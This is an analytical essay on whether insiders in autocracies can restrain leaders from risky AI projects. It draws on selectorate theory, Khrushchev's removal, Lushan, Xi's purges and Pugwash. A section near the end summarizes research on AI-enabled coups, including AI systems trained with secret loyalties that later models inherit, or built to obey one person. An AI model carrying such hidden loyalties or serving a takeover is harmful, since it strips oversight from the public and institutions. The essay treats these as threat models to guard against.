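This suggests that a warning from abroad is much more likely to produce private arguments and missed deadlines than a coup. Even these arguments and delays may be rarer than the calculation implies, because a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good. Every insider benefits from it, but whoever speaks up is punished alone, so each would rather a colleague did it unless several can find a way to act together.

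Scientists fit the theory less well than generals do. The chief engineer of an AI laboratory may have no say at all in who leads the country and therefore be outside the selectorate. But W/S measures how easily a leader can replace a backer, and there may be very few people who can do the engineer's job. Dismissing the engineer would then delay the project, which makes punishment less likely and objections safer. (An AI system able to do the engineer's work would remove this protection.)

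### Tests and criticisms of the theory

The main evidence for selectorate theory came from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the theory's four originators. They tested whether W predicted public spending, economic growth, health, corruption and many other outcomes, and it nearly always seemed to. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a serious statistical mistake in these tests. Democracies tend to have large coalitions, so isolating the effect of W requires holding democracy constant. The book's tests controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not explain. This attributed any effect shared by W and democracy to W alone, and gave the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

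Clarke and Stone reran the tests with democracy included properly. Of 70 results for W, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated, for instance, that people in countries with the largest coalitions could expect to live almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone calculated that this estimate was more than four times too high.

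The theory's originators accepted the statistical criticism. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) ran new tests on 31 public goods and private benefits. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of them, and for 25 it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

That is a respectable defence of the theory as an account of what governments provide, but the insider strategy depends on whether backers stay loyal and why. Clarke and Stone report a correlation of 0.99 between the book's measures of W and W/S, so we can't use these data to determine whether backers are loyal because members of a small coalition are well rewarded or because they would be easy to replace. The catastrophe extension treats those as separate numbers, and nobody could use these data to estimate them for a real government.

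Records of how leaders leave office are more direct evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders with small coalitions were the most likely to lose office in their first year, but also the most likely to still hold it after ten years. About 46 per cent of leaders with the smallest coalitions left through a coup, revolt or other irregular removal, compared with under 1 per cent of those with the largest. So coups are not rare in such regimes, and some insiders evidently find them worth the risk. The extension shows only that fear of a catastrophe would seldom be enough reason to take that risk.

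Even these comparisons depend on rough measurements. The researchers score S on a three-point scale and W on a five-point scale, with W based on general features of a political system, such as how openly a country recruits its chief executive. Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) examined the evidence linking W and W/S to leaders' survival. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) cite Kennedy on the difficulty of measuring the theory's main concepts, and add that the sizes of the two groups in non-democracies are hard to establish even with close study. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith respond that the critics have not offered systematically better measures. A foreign government hoping to use the theory may not know whether a leader depends on 12 people or 200, or who they are.

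Gallagher and Hanson have another objection, which matters more for the insider strategy. In their 2013 chapter, *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, they point out that the model gives everyone in the selectorate identical preferences, so only the number of backers affects policy, not who they are. They argue that this cannot explain East Asia, where narrow ruling groups in South Korea and Taiwan pursued rapid growth while North Korea's impoverished the country. China had a small coalition both before and after its economic reforms began in 1978, and they find no evidence that a change in its size caused the change of policy. They think policy changed because the coalition's members and their preferences did. The idea of a selectorate came from Susan Shirk's 1993 study of China's reforms, in which officials' preferences were central.

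This criticism helps the case for the strategy, which also assumes that insiders' views can change policy while W and S stay the same. The Chinese example supports it only in part, because insiders made those reforms after Mao's death, and restraining a leader who is still in power is harder.

Revolt can also be much more attractive than the table shows if insiders care about the country as well as their personal rewards. Suppose an insider counts the ruin of everyone else as a further loss of 400. A successful revolt removes that danger, but a failed one leaves it in place. With W/S at 0.1 and an even chance of success, the insider now does better by revolting once q passes about 29 per cent, instead of 86. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the insiders are patriots or opportunists, and cannot learn this from W or S.

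There is some reason to expect opportunists among a leader's insiders. According to *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (2012), earthquakes and similar disasters shorten the tenure of leaders with small coalitions, but the number of deaths makes little difference. In large-coalition systems, heavy death tolls do threaten a leader's hold on office. If that pattern carries over to AI, a warning that millions of citizens might die could leave an autocrat's backers unmoved, and whoever gives it would need to explain why the backers and their families would be among the dead.

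In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson call selectorate theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. One reason is that the categories of selectorate and winning coalition may mean little where succession has no formal rules or nobody follows them. Their criticism seems right about using the theory to predict what a particular general will do, but the theory is still useful for asking what the general would lose. Types of autocracy also differ greatly in how far they let a general keep an independent position.

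### New leaders and established ones

In the original model, new leaders learn immediately whom they like. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) instead model leaders who come to power with whatever support they can get, then gradually find out which backers they dislike or distrust and replace them. Kim Jong Un removed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power. Fidel Castro replaced six of his 21 original ministers by the end of 1960.

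Backers of a new leader therefore have little confidence that they will last long enough to collect later rewards, and the leader has to work hard to keep them. Those who survive several years of replacements can expect to stay, so they become more loyal and the leader can reward them less. The early insecurity affects insiders much as expected dismissal did in the earlier calculation. An insider with only an even chance of keeping a place has much less reason to tolerate a dangerous project than one whose place is secure.

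The process also affects who is left to warn. In the model, backers try to please the leader, and leaders hide their dislike of a backer until the moment of dismissal. An adviser who questions a favourite AI project gives the leader a reason for distrust, and cannot tell from a friendly reply whether the objection did any damage. After ten years of this, the inner circle may contain few people who would object to the gamble and fewer who would say so. (The model does not include disagreement over policy, so this goes a step beyond it.)

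Some evidence suggests that established autocrats take more risks. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, studied military disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. Autocrats and democratic leaders were about equally unlikely to enter a dispute when they first took office. The likelihood then rose with time in office for autocrats and fell slightly for democratic leaders. Their model also predicts that long-serving autocrats put less effort into the disputes they enter, because spending the money on private rewards does more to keep them in power. An autocrat who treated AI the same way would be more willing to gamble and less willing to pay for safeguards.

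Their best-known example is Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait in 1990 after more than a decade in power. An American-led coalition drove his army out, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. They had survived the defeat and still had positions to protect. Insiders might lose both their lives and their positions in a loss of control over AI, so the loyalty of Saddam's supporters after Kuwait is weak evidence about what they would have done if they had expected his gamble to destroy them too. But insiders would have to believe they were in such danger before the launch, while the leader could still reward and punish them.

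## Which regimes leave insiders able to restrain a leader

An insider who wants to stop a dangerous project can rarely do it alone. A general who moves against the president needs other generals to keep their troops in barracks, and an engineer who refuses to start a training run achieves nothing if a colleague starts it instead. Insiders' power to restrain a leader, the other half of the second premise, depends largely on whether they can act together, which some governments make far harder than others.

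### Why insiders wait for each other

The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), compares the insiders' problem to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose two ministers would both prefer a new leader. They will get one if they act together, but a minister who acts alone loses everything, so each will act only if confident that the other will. Ministers in this position stay out because they fear acting alone, not because they would rather leave the job to a colleague.

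If that were the whole difficulty, a conversation would solve it, since neither minister has any reason to lie to the other. But a leader can make the conversation dangerous. Suppose an official values a successful removal at 100, lying low at 50 and a failed plot at 0, and so joins only if success is more likely than not. The plotters must sound out ten colleagues, and they succeed if nobody informs on them. If each colleague has a 5 per cent chance of informing, the plot has about a 60 per cent chance of success and the official joins. If the chance of informing is 10 per cent, success falls to about 35 per cent and the official stays at home. Nobody's opinion of the leader has changed. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

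Leaders can make insiders more likely to inform on each other by controlling the secret police and rewarding informers. Weeks contrasts Stalin and Saddam Hussein, who used the intelligence services to find opponents at home, with regimes whose intelligence services answer to a junta or a politburo. She argues that in the second kind of regime, simple communication among insiders may be enough for them to restrain the leader.

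Leaders can also use appointments to make insiders less able to restrain them. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia raised obscure men to high office who had everything to lose if he fell. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet often moved senior people between posts so that none could build a following.

This affects how foreigners should deliver a warning. A private briefing can persuade one general that an AI system might escape, but that general still won't know what the others think. If they have all read the same published report, each can at least discuss it safely with the others.

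### Weeks's four types of dictatorship

Weeks studied audience costs, the domestic punishment leaders suffer for making a public threat and then backing down. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy in making believable threats, although other scholars had assumed they did because only democracies impose these costs reliably. The exceptions included personalist regimes, where the leader can stop insiders from acting together, and unstable regimes, where foreigners cannot tell whether the leader is in danger.

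This is indirect evidence that many autocrats have to answer to someone. But insiders who can punish a leader for a reckless gamble can also punish one for backing down, which makes the evidence less encouraging for the insider strategy. A leader who has publicly promised to build superintelligence first may be most afraid to pause in regimes where insiders are strong.

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks examined who starts conflicts. She sorted dictatorships by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether the regime is civilian or military.

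| Type | Regime | Can insiders check the leader? | Example | Tendency to start conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Yes | Soviet Union after Stalin | About the same as democracies |
| Junta | Military | Yes | Argentina, 1976–83 | Higher |
| Boss | Civilian | No | North Korea under Kim Il Sung | Higher |
| Strongman | Military | No | Uganda under Idi Amin | Higher |

Weeks based her measures on yes-or-no questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had used to classify dictatorships. They include whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. Weeks then estimated how likely one country in a pair was to start a militarised dispute with the other in each year from 1946 to 1999. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while the other three types were more likely to start disputes.

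The comparison between machines and bosses is the best statistical support for the second premise, because both are civilian but differ in whether insiders can check the leader. But restraint may not explain all of the difference in how often they start disputes. Weeks also argues that personalist regimes tend to bring unusually violent people to the top, and such people might start more disputes even with a strong politburo around them. Militarised disputes also include threats and minor border clashes, which are much less risky than staking the country on an untested machine.

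Insiders who can remove a leader are not necessarily cautious, as juntas show. In Frantz and Ezrow's *The Politics of Dictatorship* (2011), military rulers are the easiest dictators for insiders to unseat, because officers already have a chain of command and control the troops. Single-party leaders come next, since their insiders can organise through the party but have no soldiers of their own, and personalist leaders are the hardest to remove. Yet juntas start more conflicts than machines do. The Argentine junta removed three of its own presidents in seven years. It ousted one of them, Roberto Viola, in 1981, partly for talking to union leaders, and replaced him with Leopoldo Galtieri, who took greater risks and invaded the Falkland Islands a few months later.

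Democracies give insiders the most protection, since officials can usually criticise a leader without going to prison and can find other work if they lose their jobs. But an American president, like a personalist ruler, appoints the cabinet and can dismiss its members. The 25th Amendment allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to suspend a president they judge unable to do the job. If the president objects, keeping him out requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. The procedure is meant for incapacity, and a president who knowingly accepts the risk of an AI launch is not obviously incapacitated.

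### How leaders escape their backers

Coups by insiders are a common way for dictators to fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik counted authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose exit he could classify, insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The count leaves out leaders who died in office or left by constitutional means, so it doesn't show how likely any one leader is to be overthrown. It also doesn't show how often insiders acted because a policy was dangerous rather than because they wanted the job.

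Svolik divides dictatorships into two kinds. In a contested autocracy, the leader's allies can credibly threaten a rebellion, which limits what the leader does. An established autocrat has taken so much power that the allies can no longer credibly threaten one. A leader can gain this much power gradually, by taking over a ministry or dismissing a rival while the allies, unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, do not act. Each power grab makes the next harder to resist. Svolik thinks that few leaders become established autocrats, but those who do usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

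Insiders may lose the ability to stop a launch years before anyone proposes one. Regular meetings with fixed rules can help them, because everyone sees when the leader breaks the rules. But on Svolik's account, such institutions restrain a leader only when insiders could remove one who ignored the rules.

Whereas the loyalty norm concerns one insider's place under the next leader, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, ask whether the whole ruling group would keep power. In their model, the group removes a bad leader if

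(1 − k) × R < g × V.

Here k is the chance that the group stays in power after removing the leader, R is what its members lose if a rival group takes over, V is how much they value good policy, and g is the chance that a replacement will provide it. If R is 100, V is 60 and half of all possible replacements would provide good policy, the group acts only if its chance of losing power is below 30 per cent. Under personal rule, where k is close to zero, the group tolerates a bad leader.

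A large enough danger can change that. If good policy means cancelling a project that might kill the insiders themselves, V could be much larger. With V at 200 and the other numbers the same, they would remove the leader even if they had only a slim chance of staying in power afterwards. That would strongly favor the strategy, but the model assumes that the group can act together, which personalist leaders prevent. Besley and Kudamatsu also consider a leader who can pay to repress the group. If repression costs nothing, the leader does as he likes.

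Their evidence is about how well autocracies perform and doesn't cover military or technological gambles. The most successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than the others. Their ruling groups also seem to have found ways to choose a successor without losing power when a leader died of natural causes.

### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took several gambles. He threatened Britain and France with rockets during the Suez crisis of 1956, issued ultimatums over West Berlin from 1958, and secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962. In October 1964 his colleagues in the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, recalled him from holiday and removed him. Leonid Brezhnev replaced him as party leader.

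The Soviet plotters who removed Khrushchev had nearly everything that the theories require. Weeks recounts that they waited until they were sure of support from the KGB, majorities in the Presidium and the Central Committee, and officials from across the regional party organisation. The Central Committee mattered because Khrushchev had appealed to it in 1957 and survived after a majority of the smaller Presidium turned against him. He did not personally control the KGB and had no police force of his own. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts after his removal.

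Even so, the plot could have failed. Khrushchev's son Sergei heard about it from a former KGB guard weeks beforehand, and he recalls in his memoir that his father at first dismissed the story as nonsense. Torigian (2022) draws on newer archival sources in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* to argue that Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures and that the plotters themselves thought the attempt very risky. In his view, the outcome depended heavily on timing and personal relations, and failed policies did not make it inevitable. If removing a leader was this hard in a regime so favourable to insiders, the strategy's prospects are worse elsewhere.

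The most direct evidence of how much Khrushchev's gambles counted against him is a report that Dmitry Polyansky, a Presidium member, prepared for his removal. The passage on Cuba, published by the Wilson Center in *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev's Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964*, accuses Khrushchev of "adventurism" that had brought the world to the brink of nuclear war. It also warns that he meant to continue in the same way, citing his recent proposal for a mutual assistance treaty with Cuba and his response to anyone who might call it reckless, "To hell with them, let them scream." The report also attacks his conduct over Suez and Berlin. The Wilson Center's caption says Polyansky presented it to the Central Committee on 14 October, but Mikhail Suslov gave the main speech at that meeting, so Polyansky's charges may have had a smaller audience than the caption implies.

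Other accounts mention Khrushchev's gambles among many complaints. A 1964 Reuters dispatch, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes a list of 29 charges. The first is his handling of the quarrel with China, and the second is his errors over Cuba and Suez. Others include nepotism and "undignified" behaviour. According to Time's *A Hard Day's Night*, Suslov complained about boring speeches and the time Khrushchev banged his shoe at the United Nations, while Polyansky attacked his record on farming.

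American officials did not think that fear of war was the main cause of Khrushchev's fall either. A State Department assessment, *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964*, identified a conflict over economic resources as the most likely cause. The CIA (1964) warned that no reported explanation was clearly authentic, and that even the accounts of the Presidium's charges were fragmentary or probably hearsay. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev*, written with more hindsight, concludes that Berlin and Cuba damaged Khrushchev's authority, but that his impulsive and high-handed treatment of senior officials triggered his fall. His colleagues had come to see him as unmanageable. He had also talked of bringing younger people into the Presidium, which gave its older members a more personal reason to act.

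The gambles seem to have made it easier to remove Khrushchev without being the main reason for it. His colleagues acted two years after the missile crisis and eight years after Suez. If the crisis had led to nuclear war, they might not have survived to punish him. Removing him may have prevented a future gamble, if the proposed Cuban treaty was serious, but they had not stopped him from sending missiles to Cuba, which was his worst gamble.

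They had approved it. According to Sergei Khrushchev, when his father's colleagues raised Cuba, Suez and China, his father replied that they had made all those decisions together, and reproached them for trying to outdo one another in saying yes. A fallen leader has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the answer fits the stag hunt well, because insiders who later called the policy reckless had individually found it safer to agree.

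### Lushan, 1959

Five years earlier, a senior Chinese official had objected to a gamble while it was still under way. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward was an attempt to industrialise China rapidly by moving peasants into giant communes and putting them to work on projects such as backyard steel furnaces. It involved no foreign enemy or weapon launch, but like an AI project that might escape control, it exposed the whole country to a disaster that the leader was unwilling to take seriously.

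Defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a private letter during a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959. Peng praised the achievements of the Great Leap Forward before describing its waste and exaggerated production figures, and he blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" for some of the mistakes. Mao had the letter printed and circulated. A week later he attacked it in front of the meeting and said that if the army sided with Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another army.

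This forced everyone present to choose publicly between Peng and Mao. Several officials who shared Peng's worries, including the army's chief of staff, Huang Kecheng, lost their posts along with him. Higher-ranking leaders joined in denouncing Peng. He had recently visited the Soviet bloc, and his accusers treated the trip as a sign that he was working with Moscow. Lin Biao, whom Mao considered more dependable, replaced him as defence minister.

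Peng was one of the most celebrated soldiers in China, but he had no group behind him that had agreed to act and no institution that could overrule Mao. Historians whom Svolik cites date the change in Mao's rule to about 1958, roughly a year before Peng spoke up. Until then Mao "listened to interests within the system", and afterwards he overrode them.

His letter turned support for the Leap into a test of loyalty and may even have made things worse. Mao had been moderating the Leap before Lushan. Afterwards the party returned to its most extreme policies and launched a campaign against "right opportunists" that gave local officials strong reasons to hide bad news. The famine went on for about two more years and killed tens of millions of people. The earlier calculation about speaking up left out this risk, because it assumed that an objection would at worst leave the chance of disaster unchanged.

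### Xi Jinping and his commanders

Svolik's main example of successful power-sharing was China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. They led evenly balanced coalitions, met their colleagues regularly under agreed rules, and could serve at most two five-year terms as president. His book appeared in 2012, just before Xi Jinping took over. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe a government that has removed the restrictions on its paramount leader's power. By Weeks's criteria, China has moved from a machine towards a boss regime, so her results for twentieth-century machines are a poor guide to China now.

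The armed forces show how far this has gone. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in late 2022, including Xi, its chairman. Over the next three years Xi dismissed He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, as well as two former defence ministers and much of the leadership of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other original vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Of the original seven members, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who is in charge of military discipline, were left.

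Zhang Youxia had fought in the border war with Vietnam, and his father had served alongside Xi's father. Outsiders had long thought he was one of the few officers with both close ties to Xi and a reputation of their own. Officials accused him of corruption and of undermining the chairman's final authority over the army. Foreigners cannot tell whether he resisted Xi on some policy, built up a rival following, or was simply corrupt.

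Theory suggests that Xi now hears less bad news. Frantz and Ezrow argue that leaders with more control over who advises them tend to get worse advice, because they pick harmless people who keep quiet about anything unwelcome. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had dealt with Zhang, thought Zhang was the serving officer best able to advise Xi frankly about the losses a war would bring, and that a miscalculation was more likely without him.

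But the purged officers may not have been telling Xi the truth either. If corrupt commanders were hiding defective equipment, their replacements might report the army's condition more honestly, at least until they have problems of their own to conceal. Analysts also disagree about how the upheaval affects Xi's willingness to fight. Many think he will avoid a war while his high command is in disarray. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2025, before Zhang's fall, that this was not a safe assumption, because earlier Chinese leaders had gone to war with unprepared armies.

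Torigian's work on Khrushchev is a reason to be careful with all of these readings. Politics at the top of communist parties is ambiguous even to participants, and Khrushchev looked secure a month before he fell. Still, anyone using the strategy has to rely on visible evidence. Generals who watched Xi remove Zhang Youxia would be unwise to assume that seniority or an old friendship would protect them if they objected to an AI project. Civilian scientists may be safer, because they command no troops and so pose less of a threat.

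### When a leader needs fewer people

Insiders could also lose their power because the leader no longer needs them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could bring this about. So far, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some coups have failed because those people refused. AI systems that could do this work might be built to obey one person.

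They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly deploy military AI that obeys only him. Someone inside a laboratory might train a system with a secret loyalty, which later systems could inherit as AI helps to build them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

A leader could benefit from AI well before it can replace an army. In the earlier example, raising each colleague's chance of informing from 5 to 10 per cent was enough to keep an official out of a plot. AI that reads every message in a ministry might deter officials in the same way without any informers.

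The reply is that the most advanced AI projects still depend on scarce experts, who are as hard to replace as the chief engineer in the earlier example. Perhaps only a few hundred people understand how to train a leading model. On this view, AI first shifts power from generals to researchers, and only later reduces the power of both groups.

That seems right for now, but laboratories are working hard to automate their own research, so the experts are likely to have the most influence before the system the leader wants is finished. A chief engineer who waits for conclusive evidence of danger may be replaceable by the time that evidence appears.

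Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest ways to keep some of the old restraint on leaders. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions so that no single leader controls them. The people who run the AI projects would have to agree to these measures, and a leader who already dominates a government has little reason to do so.

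However, replacing unreliable officers with machines makes sense for such a leader only if the machines are more obedient. A ruler who has purged the army out of fear of disloyalty might be unusually interested in evidence that an AI system could disobey too.

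## Pugwash and the effect of scientists' warnings on Soviet policy

American scientists tested the third premise, that a warning can reach insiders from outside, decades before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In the 1960s the Soviet government regarded missile defence as a humane way to protect its cities. A group of American scientists thought missile defence would speed up the arms race and make nuclear war more likely, and they tried to convince the scientists who advised Soviet leaders. They worked mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the private meetings that grew out of them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but it is hard to say how much the scientists influenced that decision.

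### Who came to Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It led to a meeting two years later, when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both blocs to gather at his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Later conferences elsewhere kept the name. Participants were supposed to speak for themselves, though many knew people in power. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went to the 1960 conference in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser.

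Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to attend Pugwash meetings. According to Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020), the Presidium of the Central Committee approved all four members of the first delegation. The delegation's head, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist, a party member since 1932 and a senior official of the Academy of Sciences. Vladimir Pavlichenko went as his translator and aide, and monitored the meeting for the KGB.

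A month after the conference, Topchiev reported to the Academy's leadership. He mentioned fierce political disagreements with the Americans, but concluded that scientists from different systems could find "a common language" on the vital interests of mankind. Lüscher points out that Topchiev had reasons to say both, since the disagreements showed that he had conceded nothing and the common language gave the party grounds to let him attend again.

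The party also wanted to use the conferences for propaganda. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, saw them as support for Soviet disarmament proposals. The Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a large meeting in Moscow, which more than 2,000 scientists and scholars attended in September 1957.

American scientists faced pressure at home too. According to Sachse, who wrote about Eaton's role in the same volume, several withdrew from the Moscow conference because they feared attacks from anti-communists during the 1960 presidential election, and the organisers had to postpone the meeting. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista writes that the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash in the early 1960s.

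Supervision limited what Soviet delegates could say, but their closeness to the government also made them worth talking to. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that they always defended their government's position. He still valued the contact, because his own ideas could quickly reach Soviet leaders through them. The drawback for the insider strategy is that outsiders could not use such a channel to reach insiders behind the leader's back. (The same may be true of today's talks between American and Chinese AI experts.)

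### Why a defence might be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union began building one around Moscow in the early 1960s. Some hypothetical numbers show why the Americans objected.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim still has 200, enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities, so neither side wants to start a war. Now suppose each side builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles. Whoever attacks first can then shoot down every missile fired in return, so in a crisis each government has a reason to strike before the other does.

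A government that expects this can restore its deterrent by putting another 200 missiles on submarines, where a surprise attack cannot reach them. If both sides do this, each has paid for defences and extra missiles without becoming any safer. Even a poor defence can prompt this buildup, because the other side's planners do not know how well it works and prepare for the worst.

In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that both countries could give up large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which he thought would cost at least 15 to 20 billion dollars. The Soviets at first flatly refused. PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organisation, explains that the Soviets then considered defence moral and offence immoral. Jack Ruina, an American electrical engineer, made a similar case to Soviet scientists that year, also without success.

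Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group after Topchiev's death, later admitted that his side had not thought Ruina's proposal worth analysing. They remembered the destruction of the Second World War too vividly. He said they could not put a ban on defences alone to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves".

### The study group and the change of position

The Americans kept trying in smaller meetings. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, traces the idea of a US-Soviet study group to the 1960 Moscow conference. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. Because the same people met repeatedly, the Americans had several chances to explain why limits on defences might suit the Soviet Union as well as the United States.

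Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the main study of Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy, gives evidence that private contact changed Millionshchikov's mind. Two American scientists who talked to him before and after informal meetings in 1964 found him more sympathetic to their argument by the end of the year.

Soviet leaders were still unpersuaded by the case against missile defences in June 1967, when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that the United States would have to answer Soviet defences with more offensive missiles. Kosygin was indignant, because he believed defences saved lives and wanted to limit offensive weapons first. In September, McNamara announced a "thin" American anti-ballistic missile system, supposedly to stop a small Chinese attack.

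The following month Millionshchikov invited a group of Americans to Moscow. According to an American government report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), he particularly wanted to discuss the ABM race. The visitors were not entirely independent of their own government. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records a discussion with American officials on 5 December, when almost all of the study group thought the most useful result would be bringing the Soviet Union into official talks. Doty told his hosts that the group's views on strategy were close to the administration's.

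The meeting took place on 28–30 December, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records it in detail. Doty argued that each side would assume the worst about the other's defences and overreact. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether ABM systems had triggered the development of missiles with several warheads. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, replied that the United States was already developing such missiles in response to Soviet defences, which was more persuasive than predicting an arms race.

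The Soviet scientists made some concessions. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocket specialist, thought that missiles would become more accurate and reliable whatever happened to defences, but he acknowledged that defences might affect how many missiles a country built. The hosts' proposed agenda included ways to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin. Yet Shchukin argued at length that building missile defences was perfectly moral.

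Millionshchikov thought that the Americans had also changed their position. He recalled that in 1964 they had wanted to ban only defensive weapons. Now they were willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet side had long wanted, and several of his colleagues welcomed the change.

Millionshchikov did not offer to take the argument to the government immediately. He said that if he recommended it to a Soviet leader, he would face questions like a student in an examination, and that he did not yet have the answers. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he had changed his mind three years earlier. Perhaps he agreed with the Americans in principle but doubted the details. He may also have been choosing his words carefully. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a general from the General Staff, a first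 deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel among the silent observers.

Influence could also run from Moscow to Washington. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, was one of the American visitors. During a discussion of Vietnam, he said he could recall occasions when a credible outside voice had tipped the balance between conflicting recommendations to an American president. He was suggesting that Moscow could affect American policy in much the way the insider strategy proposes.

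In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union agreed to official talks on offensive and defensive weapons. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969, and by then Soviet negotiators were willing to discuss strict limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. Leonid Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two ABM sites, a limit they later cut to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

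### How strong the causal claim is

Evangelista argues that the scientists had a real effect on Soviet policy. They had personal and professional ties to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials in charge of arms control, and they argued against ABM systems during the years when Soviet policy changed. Soviet leaders also followed their discussions. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, for example, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their quarrel drew the leadership's attention. Soviet officials later used the American argument in public and in private talks.

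However, very little evidence survives of scientists taking the argument directly to Soviet leaders. Soviet secrecy could explain why, but this most important step remains uncertain. Soviet officials may also have repeated the American argument because it helped them negotiate, whether or not they believed it. Evangelista found a report that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972, four months after the treaty, particularly valuable. Its purpose was to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so Millionshchikov had a reason to make the conferences sound influential.

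The treaty also has other explanations. Defending the whole country would have been enormously expensive, and Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the United States and an arms control agreement to demonstrate them.

Technical failure may have mattered more than scientists' warnings. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes Moscow's missile defence system of the late 1960s as "hopelessly inadequate", because its designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, had judged in 1966 that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm it. If Soviet engineers had told their leaders the same thing, the leaders could have signed the ABM Treaty without believing that good defences were dangerous, since they would have been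 giving up a system that did not work.

American bargaining is a third explanation. By 1969 the United States had its own ABM programme, and the Soviet Union had a reason to stop it before American engineers built a better system. American officials could also make the scientists' argument themselves, as McNamara had done with Kosygin in person. PIR Center writes that American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders, but does not say that it came through Pugwash.

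Kubbig makes the strongest claim, that American scientists radically changed the Soviet leadership's position. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly.

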